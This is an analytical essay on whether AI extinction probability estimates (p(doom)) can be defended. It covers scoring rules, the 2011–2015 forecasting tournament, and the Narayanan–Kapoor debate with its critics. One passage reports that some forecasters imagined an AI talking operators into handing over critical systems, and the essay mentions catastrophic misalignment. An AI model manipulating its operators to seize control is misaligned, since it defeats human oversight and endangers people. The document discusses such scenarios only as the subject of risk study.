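# Defenses of numerical AI risk estimates drawn from forecasting practice

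## Probability as degree of belief, and how forecasts are scored

Some AI researchers, forecasters and public officials estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Such an estimate is informally called "p(doom)". In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with top accuracy in earlier forecasting contests) gave AI-caused extinction by the end of the century a 0.38% chance. AI experts gave it 3%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* Critics question these estimates because nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in July 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to inform policy.

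Forecasters draw on their own practice to defend numerical estimates. They argue that numbers are clearer than words, that even a rough number carries some information, and that trained forecasters have shown skill on events without close precedent. The strength of this defense depends first on what the numbers mean and how to tell a good forecaster from a bad one.

### Frequencies and beliefs

"Probability" commonly means either a long-run frequency or a degree of belief. A long-run frequency is how often an outcome occurs in a well-defined set of cases. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an American's annual risk of dying in a flood, which is about 1 in 8 million. Anyone with the death records can check that figure by counting. A degree of belief, or subjective probability, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures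 how strongly a person expects something, given what they know. The chance that Greece leaves the eurozone is a subjective probability because no country has ever left, so there are no cases to count. AI extinction probabilities are also subjective.

In practice forecasters mix the two, because a person forming a belief about a new event often starts by counting past ones. The set of past cases they count is the reference class, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred within it. Choosing the class takes judgment, and the choice affects the base rate. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Iraq in 2003. US intelligence agencies judged it highly probable that the country had programs for weapons of mass destruction, but it turned out to have no such weapons. Eight of the world's 194 countries had nuclear weapons or were suspected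 of having them, a base rate of about 4%. Counting chemical and biological weapons as well raises it to 26 in 194, or 13%. Narrowing the class to the Middle East gives 3 in 18, or 17%. These figures differ by a factor of four, but all are far below near-certainty, and Chang and colleagues found no record that the analysts had considered any of them.

### Calibration and discrimination

A single subjective probability is hard to call right or wrong, since an event given a 30% chance can still happen. Many forecasts together can be judged on two separate qualities. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination, also called resolution, means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

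Suppose Anna and Ben forecast the same ten events, and four of them happen. Anna gives every event 40%. Her calibration is perfect, since 40% of the events happen, but her forecasts have no discrimination, so nobody could use them to tell which four events to prepare for. Ben gives 90% to each of the four events that happen and 60% to each of the six that do not. His discrimination is perfect, but his calibration is bad because none of the events he put at 60% happen. Someone could similarly be good at seeing which technological dangers are serious but prone to overstate them all.

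### How to score a forecast

Forecasters want one number that reflects both qualities. The usual choice is the Brier score, which goes back to a 1950 paper in a meteorology journal. Write p for the stated probability and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Over N questions,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better and 0 is perfect. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of whatever probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

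Logarithmic score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

Here 0 is again perfect, and worse forecasts earn more negative numbers. This is how forecasts of 70% and 95% fare under each rule on a single event:

| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | happens | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 95% | happens | 0.0025 | −0.05 |
| 70% | does not happen | 0.49 | −1.20 |
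| 95% | does not happen | 0.9025 | −3.00 |

Raising a forecast from 70% to 95% improves the score a little if the event happens and worsens it much more if it does not. The logarithmic rule penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier rule. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1 on that question, which later successes can dilute, but a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no number of later successes can offset.

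Anna's Brier score over her ten forecasts is 0.24 and Ben's is 0.22, because Ben's sorting lowers his score slightly more than his exaggeration raises it. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) write the score as calibration error minus resolution plus a term for how variable the events were, which the forecaster cannot influence. Anna's score is 0 − 0 + 0.24, and Ben's is 0.22 − 0.24 + 0.24.

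Both rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let q be the probability the forecaster privately holds and p the one they announce. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on p. The first is never negative and is zero only when p = q, so reporting a probability higher or lower than one's actual belief makes the expected score worse. Many natural-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying 100%, which would give them a reason to exaggerate.

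A proper scoring rule can also stop being proper because of how it is applied. In the tournament described below, the organizers averaged each forecaster's Brier score over all the days a question was open. If an event happens early, its question closes early, so each day before the event counts for more in the average than it would have if nothing had happened. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) points out that this gives forecasters a reason to raise their probabilities for such events slightly.

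### The tournament of 2011 to 2015

Most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from one research program. Before it began, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had reported in a 2005 book on about 29,000 predictions by 284 political experts, who were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. But those experts were promised anonymity and had no particular reason to try hard. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, wanted to know how good forecasts could get when people did try. From 2011 to 2015 it ran a tournament among five university-based teams, called *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, to find better ways to draw out, weight and combine many people's judgments. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers, won. After two years it was so far ahead that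 IARPA stopped funding the other four teams.

IARPA wrote the competition's questions, which included whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011 and who would win Taiwan's presidential election in January 2012. Others dealt with oil prices, naval clashes and changes of leadership. According to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), a question had to matter to US policy, have an unambiguous answer, and resolve within a reasonable time, generally less than a year. Over the first three years, questions stayed open for 114 days on average. IARPA also tried to leave out events with a chance below 10% or above 90%, as too easy. The resulting record is therefore mostly about events a few months away, with probabilities in the middle of the scale. A 0.38% chance of something by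 2100 is outside that range in both probability and time.

The forecasters were volunteers, mostly American men with at least a bachelor's degree, who received a gift card worth $150 or $250 for a year's participation, however well they did. The project was an experiment as well as a contest, because the researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team.

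The training took less than an hour and taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates, use statistical models where they existed and watch for biases such as overconfidence. Chang and colleagues report that trained forecasters had Brier scores between 6% and 12% better than untrained ones in each of the four years. In the last year, forecasters also ticked boxes to show which of the taught principles they had used in a forecast, and those who ticked reference classes were more accurate. This is only a correlation, but it fits the advice. Forecasters who worked in online teams, where they swapped news articles and criticized one another's reasoning, also beat people working alone in both of the years that Mellers and colleagues analyzed in 2014.

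At the end of the first year, the researchers took the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve. The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions open at least a month. The project used Brier's original version of the score, which adds the squared gap for "yes" to the squared gap for "no" and so runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

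| Group, second year | First week | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Alone, training | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Team, training | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.07 |

In the first week a question was open, untrained people working alone did barely better than chance. Superforecasters did much better from the start, and everyone improved as the closing date approached, partly because later news made the outcome easier to predict.

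The scores of the first year's winners did not drift back toward the average, as they should have if the winners had simply been lucky. This is good evidence of skill, but it does not show how much of their advantage over other forecasters they had at the start, because the researchers then gave them excellent teammates and a flattering title, and they put in far more effort, making 7.8 predictions per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) write in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the debate over "how super" these forecasters are was still open, and that nobody had tested what ordinary forecasters would do with the same encouragement.

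### Combining many forecasts

The project's biggest single gain came from the arithmetic used to combine forecasts. An aggregate forecast is one probability computed from many people's forecasts, and the simplest is the average. The project's best method gave extra weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records, took the geometric mean of the odds, and then usually pushed the result away from 50%. For example, forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% correspond to odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 4 to 1. The geometric mean of those odds is 2.41 to 1, or about 71%. Raising it to a power, say 2, pushes the forecast up to 5.8 to 1, or 85%.

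This last step makes the combined forecast more extreme because, when three people lean the same way based on different evidence, their combined evidence is stronger than any one of them knows. This doesn't hold if they have all read the same newspaper, so the researchers estimated the right power from data rather than assuming it. Tetlock and colleagues credit these statistical methods with an improvement of about 35% over plain averaging, compared with roughly 10% each for recruiting better forecasters, for training, and for teams and markets.

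A prediction market combines opinions through trade. Participants buy and sell a contract that pays, for example, $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a given date. A price of $0.60 implies a chance of roughly 60%. Anyone who thinks the chance is 80% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. The US intelligence agencies had such a market on their classified network from 2010 to 2020, which used points instead of money. It drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*).

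### What the tournament found

The project's best aggregates were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts. They beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%, and the other university teams by 40%. The 86.2% includes the last days of each question, when the answer was often nearly obvious, so the comparisons with other forecasters, who faced the same questions, are better evidence. Tetlock recalled in a class published by Edge (2015) that IARPA had thought beating the crowd's simple average by 20% would be ambitious in the first year, and by 50% in the fourth. The superforecasters' averaged forecasts passed the fourth-year goal in the second year.

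Moore and colleagues measured calibration across 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. On average, forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points. The gap was 4.3 points among untrained people working alone and 0.7 among trained people in teams. The forecasts covered the whole probability scale, and outcomes given higher probabilities happened more often, so the good calibration did not come from giving every question the same cautious number, as Anna did.

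Stated probabilities matched outcomes least well at the extremes. People said they were certain in 7.8% of forecasts and were right in only 84% of those, whereas forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time. This weakness matters for AI extinction probabilities, which are often close to zero, although the worst errors came from people who said they were certain soon after a question opened.

A forecaster's score on a single question is weak evidence of skill. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began near the base rate of about 20% and sensibly lowered their numbers as quiet weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams ended up with a score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31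 of untrained people working alone. But the trained teams did better on average over each year's questions, 85 in the first year and 114 in the second, which is a reason to judge forecasters on a track record rather than on single cases.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

According to a popular version of these results, superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read secret material. The claim goes back to a November 2013 Washington Post column in which David Ignatius reported that the "top forecasters" had done about 30% better than the average analyst with access to intercepts. Members of the Good Judgment Project later repeated it in print. When technicalities and colleagues looked for the study behind it, they found none that compared superforecasters with analysts.

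An unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and others compared the Good Judgment Project's best aggregate forecast with the intelligence agencies' classified prediction market. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company Good Judgment, the aggregate was 34.7% more accurate on 139 questions from the fall of 2013 to the early summer of 2014. It combined forecasts from the project's ordinary forecasters and its superforecasters, and the company says it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

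The two sides also combined opinions differently. The project used its weighting and sharpening algorithm, while the analysts used a thinly traded market. When technicalities and colleagues compared like with like, the project's advantage mostly disappeared. Its own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the simple average of its forecasters did notably worse. They suspect that the same algorithm would have helped the analysts a good deal, but nobody has tried it. It is also unclear whether the analysts were forecasting within their expertise, since a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been forecasting the price of the ruble.

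Comparisons with the analysts' ordinary written work are no easier. Samotin and colleagues report that the classified market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, but the reports seldom contain numbers, so five other analysts had to infer probabilities from them after stating their own. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is...*, found a correlation of 0.98 between the accuracy of the inferred probabilities and the accuracy of each analyst's own forecasts. The reports' score may therefore have largely measured how well those five analysts forecast. In the only study technicalities and colleagues found comparing a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, also unpublished, the forecasters did about 3% better.

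## The 2024 argument against AI extinction probabilities and the replies to it

Researchers could score the forecasters of 2011 to 2015 because their questions resolved within months. Nobody can do that for a forecast of human extinction by 2100. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, his doctoral student, made the case against official use of such forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024). Their argument has six premises:

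1. A government that adopts costly policies owes the public reasons that the public can check.
2. AI extinction has no reference class, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases.
3. No theory describes the process well enough for anyone to calculate the probability.
4. What remains is guesswork, and the guesses differ by orders of magnitude.
5. Nobody can measure skill at such guesses, so a good track record cannot stand in for reasons.
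6. Several biases push the numbers up.

They conclude that governments should not base policy on these numbers, and above all should not restrict AI development because of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not reject forecasting in general. They do not object to extinction forecasts made as academic work or to help companies make private decisions. They accept that a one-off event can have a probability, and say they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who has defended that view. They also think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, because someone who predicted earlier milestones well will probably predict later ones well. Their objection to extinction forecasts is empirical, and they allow that better evidence could in theory remove it.

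### Reasons the public can check

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers, unlike bookmakers, must explain the probabilities they act on, because a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and run. The companies and users who benefit from these models would lose something now to reduce a risk they may not believe in. The government would have to tell them why, and it can't if the forecaster hasn't explained the estimate.

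Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in August 2024 with *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She wrote that everyone makes claims about the future, whether or not they call them forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Hickman asked how large that increase would be and how small a risk must be to count as negligible, since readers can hold a writer to a number more easily than to a word.

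Hickman is right that the public learns more exactly from a number what an official believes, but they don't learn why the official believes it. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), concedes much of this. He says policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and easier to rely on analysts who can explain what drives a risk. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the XPT for publishing its forecasters' reasoning. Both sides could accept that an official who uses a forecast should publish the number and the reasons for it, but they would still disagree about whether the reasons behind existing estimates are good enough.

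Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that numbers communicate well. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But they add that 15% is about a thousand times higher than any estimate they would call techno-optimist, which puts their own limit near 0.015%. They could hardly have expressed the size of this disagreement with Khan without using numbers.

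Some people who think the danger is very high also dislike these numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superhuman AI could kill everyone, wishes people would stop exchanging them. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quotes him comparing p(doom) to the "insane made-up" forecasts of AI's arrival that people around him used to swap at parties. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction, which may be a more useful question for an official because the answer is something to do.

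### Past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a spectrum according to how closely past cases resemble them, with coin tosses at one end. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, which is good enough for pricing a policy. The probability of a Greek exit from the eurozone is harder to estimate. Philip Tetlock suggests treating it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, and these may have different base rates. Past cases resemble AI extinction even less. People have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these provides any information about whether people will build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of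 it.

Hickman replies that many of the gravest risks lack a clear reference class, and people still have to think about them. She cites James Acton, who wrote for Metaculus about nuclear escalation. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, though they have come close several times since. Acton compares forecasting their use today to forecasting the 2024 US presidential election using only the elections held before the electoral system changed in 1804. He still thinks the exercise is worthwhile because it makes forecasters ask how a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would change the odds, or how a first Russian nuclear strike would change the odds of further escalation.

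This is a good defense of the exercise but a weaker defense of the resulting number, which Acton's own comparison suggests could be far off. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that past breakthroughs and disasters offer qualitative insight, and they object only to turning that insight into a percentage. Yet they say that AI extinction differs from other events in degree and not in kind, and they don't say how large the difference must be before a percentage stops being useful.

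Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who made the 2024 argument, also rely on a reference class in their own forecast of AI's future. Their long essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, with economic effects that arrive over decades. They say they have not tried to quantify probabilities and are describing the "median outcome", but taken literally, a median is a statement about probability, with half the probability on either side. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) disputes the comparison on the grounds that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first without AI continuing the pattern of earlier technologies. Choosing electricity over the extinction of animal species as a guide to AI assumes that AI resembles electricity more, and people can argue about that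 with evidence.

### Calculation from theory

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists can still estimate the chance of one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests and some assumptions from physics to calculate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.

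Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI risk estimates have no basis comparable to the one for asteroid risk. Some researchers estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need by estimating the brain's and assuming that AI must match it. Narayanan and Kapoor find those assumptions far shakier than the ones about asteroids, and they point out that such estimates don't address whether people would lose control of AI.

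One reply comes from the history of nuclear power. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* recounts that in 1966 experts realized a core meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers meant to contain it. US regulators then had to argue that such accidents were possible but improbable enough to accept, which required numbers. Before the first big study, WASH-1400, a technical adviser wondered whether they dared attempt it "till we really know how". The 1975 report met fierce criticism, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But because the analysts had written down their assumptions, reviewers could criticize particular data sources and modeling choices.

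A bad first estimate can therefore lead to a better one. For AI, that depends on whether someone can break the risk into parts and measure them. Reactor analysts could estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves. The XPT's forecasters, as Narayanan and Kapoor read their explanations, had no quantitative models, least of all for what happens once powerful AI exists. It is hard to say what the measurable parts would be at that stage.

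Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a good model could be wrong. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that a risk estimate should allow for errors in the assessment itself, and that this allowance often dominates when the risk is small and poorly understood. No model can calculate the chance that it is itself mistaken, so they infer that a forecaster who follows Bostrom's advice must guess. But astronomers would have to make the same allowance for asteroids, and if any guesswork disqualified an estimate, every estimate would be disqualified. AI estimates differ in that the guess is nearly the whole number rather than a correction to a calculation.

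### Guesswork and the spread of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor write that subjective probabilities without past cases or a theory behind them are "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the XPT, where the estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster still differed by a factor of at least 100 after months of debate. In their written explanations, some forecasters described an AI that talks operators into handing over critical systems, or one that cools the planet to make computers run faster and kills everyone by accident. Others thought AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes the forecasters' hunches any more credible than other people's.

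Liron Shapira, who hosts the AI risk podcast Doom Debates, devoted an episode to the argument within about a week. In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), he attributed the argument to "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". On the Bayesian view, every probability expresses a degree of belief, whether it comes from insurance records or a hunch, so calling an estimate subjective is not a criticism. People should revise their probabilities as evidence comes in.

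That is a fair answer to the phrase about feelings dressed up as numbers, but not to the rest of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor accept subjective probabilities in principle and object that these particular ones have little evidence behind them. A Bayesian can make the same objection. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* does so, although it favors quantifying uncertainty in general. It calls a probability "canonical" if it stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the same evidence. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical in this sense, but the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe is not.

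Bayesians can keep disagreeing after seeing the same evidence. Suppose one person starts at one in a million and another at 10%, and both see evidence that they agree is ten times likelier if AI is going to cause extinction than if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by ten, so the first moves to about one in 100,000 and the second to about 53%. Both have updated correctly, yet the second estimate is still more than 50,000 times the first. Enough evidence would eventually bring them together, but evidence that strong is scarce for an event with no precedent. A forecaster can state either number consistently with Bayesian reasoning, but an official can't use that reasoning alone to decide which to adopt.

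Hickman accepts the spread in estimates because people have different information, different views of how the world works, and different expectations about whether governments will intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected that a repeat of the XPT might produce different numbers. Hickman calls that a feature because much of the value of a crowd's forecast comes from watching it change, as Metaculus's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine did in the weeks before the invasion. An estimate should change when there is news, but not because the organizers reworded the question or recruited different people, which also worried Narayanan and Kapoor. Researchers would have to ask similar people the same question repeatedly to tell these causes apart.

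Karger hopes to track beliefs about extinction risk, and about which policies would work, the way surveys track inflation expectations. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has regularly asked economists since the 1960s what they expect US inflation, growth and unemployment to be, and researchers at the Federal Reserve follow the answers carefully. Karger argues that officials already rely on forecasts without stating them. Participants in congressional hearings on AI assume that the risk is large enough to matter but seldom say what probability they start from, which makes it hard to find out where they disagree.

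The analogy works for tracking opinion but not for judging accuracy. The government publishes an inflation figure soon after each forecast, so economists can see who was wrong, but extinction forecasts can never be checked that way. Karger acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the XPT's figures could be too high or too low. For now, he can offer a careful record of what people believe. Narayanan and Kapoor are more critical, describing the same figures as a reflection of how much different groups of participants "fret about AI".

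### The cyberattack example

Hickman illustrates the use of numbers with an imagined disagreement. A skeptic puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a million, and a worried person puts it at 10%. Both would become more concerned if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The skeptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would rise only to 10.2%, having largely expected it. These different reactions reveal more about how the two see the world than their initial extinction estimates do.

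The skeptic's numbers, however, contradict one another. Write E for extinction and C for the cyberattack. What the skeptic believes today has to equal the average of what they would believe with and without the attack, weighted by how likely each case is:

P(E) = P(E given C) × P(C) + P(E given no C) × P(no C)

The first term alone is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. That is already ten times the one in a million the skeptic started with, and the second term cannot be negative. Solving for the missing probability gives the last row of this table:

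| | Skeptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, today | 0.0001% | 10% |
| Chance of the attack | 1% | 80% |
| Extinction, if the attack happens | 0.1% | 10.2% |
| Extinction, if it does not (implied) | −0.0009% | 9.2% |

If the skeptic believes the risk is one in a million today and gives the attack a 1% chance, the attack can raise their estimate to at most one in 10,000, and only if they think extinction is impossible without it. To reach one in 1,000, they would have to start at one in 100,000 or higher, or give the attack at most a 0.1% chance. Hickman also calls the skeptic's update tenfold, but going from one in a million to one in 1,000 is a thousandfold increase.

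The slip supports Hickman's broader point. If she had written that the skeptic "would become a good deal more worried", nobody could have found anything wrong with it. Because she used numbers, readers can check the arithmetic and find the contradiction, and a real skeptic who had made it would learn that at least one of their beliefs had to change. The slip also gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that handling very small probabilities takes training that most people lack, since Hickman works in forecasting and still got them wrong. The worried person's numbers are perfectly consistent but might still be wildly mistaken. In a comment under her post, Hickman said that she doesn't think single-number forecasts are a very good way of spelling out people's models of the world.

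### Track records

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still ask people to trust it because of past success. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections who predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. That record shouldn't make anyone take the prediction more seriously, because skill at forecasting elections has no obvious bearing on aliens. They also use a thought experiment about two forecasters to argue that exaggerating very small risks barely affects a forecaster's score.

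Because long-range forecasts take so long to check, researchers have devised reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method has produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. But the method relies on people getting closer to the truth by working harder, and on their having no easier way to guess what others will say. There may be little evidence about AI extinction to find, however hard forecasters work. And now that the XPT's medians have been published, forecasters can use them to guess what others will say.

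Hickman would look at forecasts about AI that resolve sooner. If someone is constantly surprised by how fast AI improves, she says, others should hesitate to believe them when they call it all hype. If Metaculus forecasters keep getting the pace about right, they probably understand something about what drives it. Narayanan and Kapoor's comments on milestones partly agree with this, but they warn that the milestones people forecast are often poor stand-ins for what matters. At the time, more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but thought that people could not even tell from exam results whether AI would replace workers. They would rather see forecasts of changes in the labor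 market or of military spending on AI, though these are hard to define.

Karger describes a follow-up to the XPT in which skeptics gave a 90% chance, and worried participants 88%, that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The skeptics put the risk of human extinction from AI by that date at 0.1%, and the worried group put it at 25%. The groups agreed about how capable AI would become but not about what would happen then, so even a perfect record of predicting capabilities could hardly have shown which group to believe.

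### Which way the biases run

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why the numbers may be too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. The forecasting community overlaps heavily with the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about extinction. Because there is so little evidence to change anyone's mind, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people mostly keep the views they arrived with. Averaging their forecasts won't correct the bias if they all lean the same way.

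Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, complained that the essay lists the biases that might push p(doom) up and leaves out the ones that might push it down. Several could push it down. People who work for AI companies have money and reputations at stake, and a forecaster may not want to sound like a doomsday preacher. Scoring can also favor forecasters who underestimate a rare risk. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, it will take 50 years to arrive on average, and until it does, someone who says "almost zero" every year will have a better score than someone who correctly says 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that there are reasons for underestimation, but they find them less persuasive and consider them beside the point because of who bears the burden of proof.

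They argue that one upward bias comes from the logarithmic score, which penalizes anyone who rules out something that then happens so heavily that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates will rationally report a number near the top. In another footnote they say more exactly that the rule rewards reporting the mean of the range, which can be far above the median. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million, one in ten thousand or one in a hundred. The median is 0.01% and the mean is 0.34%, about 34 times higher. But reporting the mean is not really a bias, because it is the correct probability for this forecaster to hold. Out of three million worlds, a million at each level of risk, AI would destroy 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101, which is 0.34%. One can still ask whether the forecaster had good reason to give the one-in-a-hundred case so much weight.

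Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all the estimates, but they say that if any deserve weight, the superforecasters' do, because past research found that experts on a subject forecast less well than trained forecasters. The comparisons with intelligence analysts only weakly support this claim, so they give little reason to prefer the superforecasters' median to the AI experts'.

### The burden of proof

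Byrnes also complains that the essay treats "p(doom) is unknowable" as if it meant "p(doom) is very low". Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful on balance "even if the risk is negligible". He asks why the policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. If nobody can tell a 0.01% risk from a 10% risk, a policy that would be disastrous at 10% needs as much justification as one that would be wasteful at 0.01%.

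Narayanan and Kapoor reply that advocates of restrictive policies have to defend their high estimates, including against the charge of upward bias, because they use them to justify limits on other people's freedom, and that low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone used them to justify restrictions.

This is a reasonable rule for deciding what a government may do. Criminal courts have a similar one, since the accused goes free unless the prosecution proves its case. But an acquittal doesn't show that the accused is innocent, and a failure to prove that the risk is 10% doesn't show that it is small. Concluding that extinction is unlikely requires a separate argument.

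A government can build a burden of proof into an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, d the amount by which a policy would reduce its probability, and C the policy's cost. The usual rule is to adopt the policy if d × L is greater than C. A government that is wary of restricting freedom could require d × L to be greater than, say, five times C, but it would still need some idea of d.

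Narayanan and Kapoor reject the whole expected-loss calculation. With billions of lives at stake, they say, even a 1% risk would seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, so a made-up number could do great damage. Among 8 billion people, a 1% risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% risk to 800,000. Some people also count everyone who might ever live, which makes the loss so large that even a tiny probability of extinction outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. By 2025 they were stressing that restricting AI might make a catastrophe more likely, so it is uncertain whether restrictions would raise or lower the risk.

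A reader of the 2024 essay raised another difficulty in the comments. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, and then estimate how much deflection would help. AI has no such baseline, because the companies that build it also work on making it controllable, if only so that their products do what customers want. An AI extinction probability therefore already includes a guess about how people will respond, and an official could not learn from even an accurate one what a given policy would achieve.

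In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations" and argue that governments should instead prefer policies that people with very different values can accept, and that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if their underlying assumptions are wrong. This partly answers Byrnes's complaint, because the assumptions that could be wrong include the one that AI is a normal technology. Early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers would help in either case. But the essay also advises governments to pursue, cautiously, policies such as promoting open model releases, while admitting that these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A government that takes this advice is relying on such an AI being unlikely, even if it never estimates the probability.

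The same essay calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers never intended with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It compares this risk to that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements ruled out an impact. A risk can therefore be speculative in this sense and still have a useful probability. But the 2% estimate came from measurements of YR4's path, and no AI extinction probability is based on comparable evidence.

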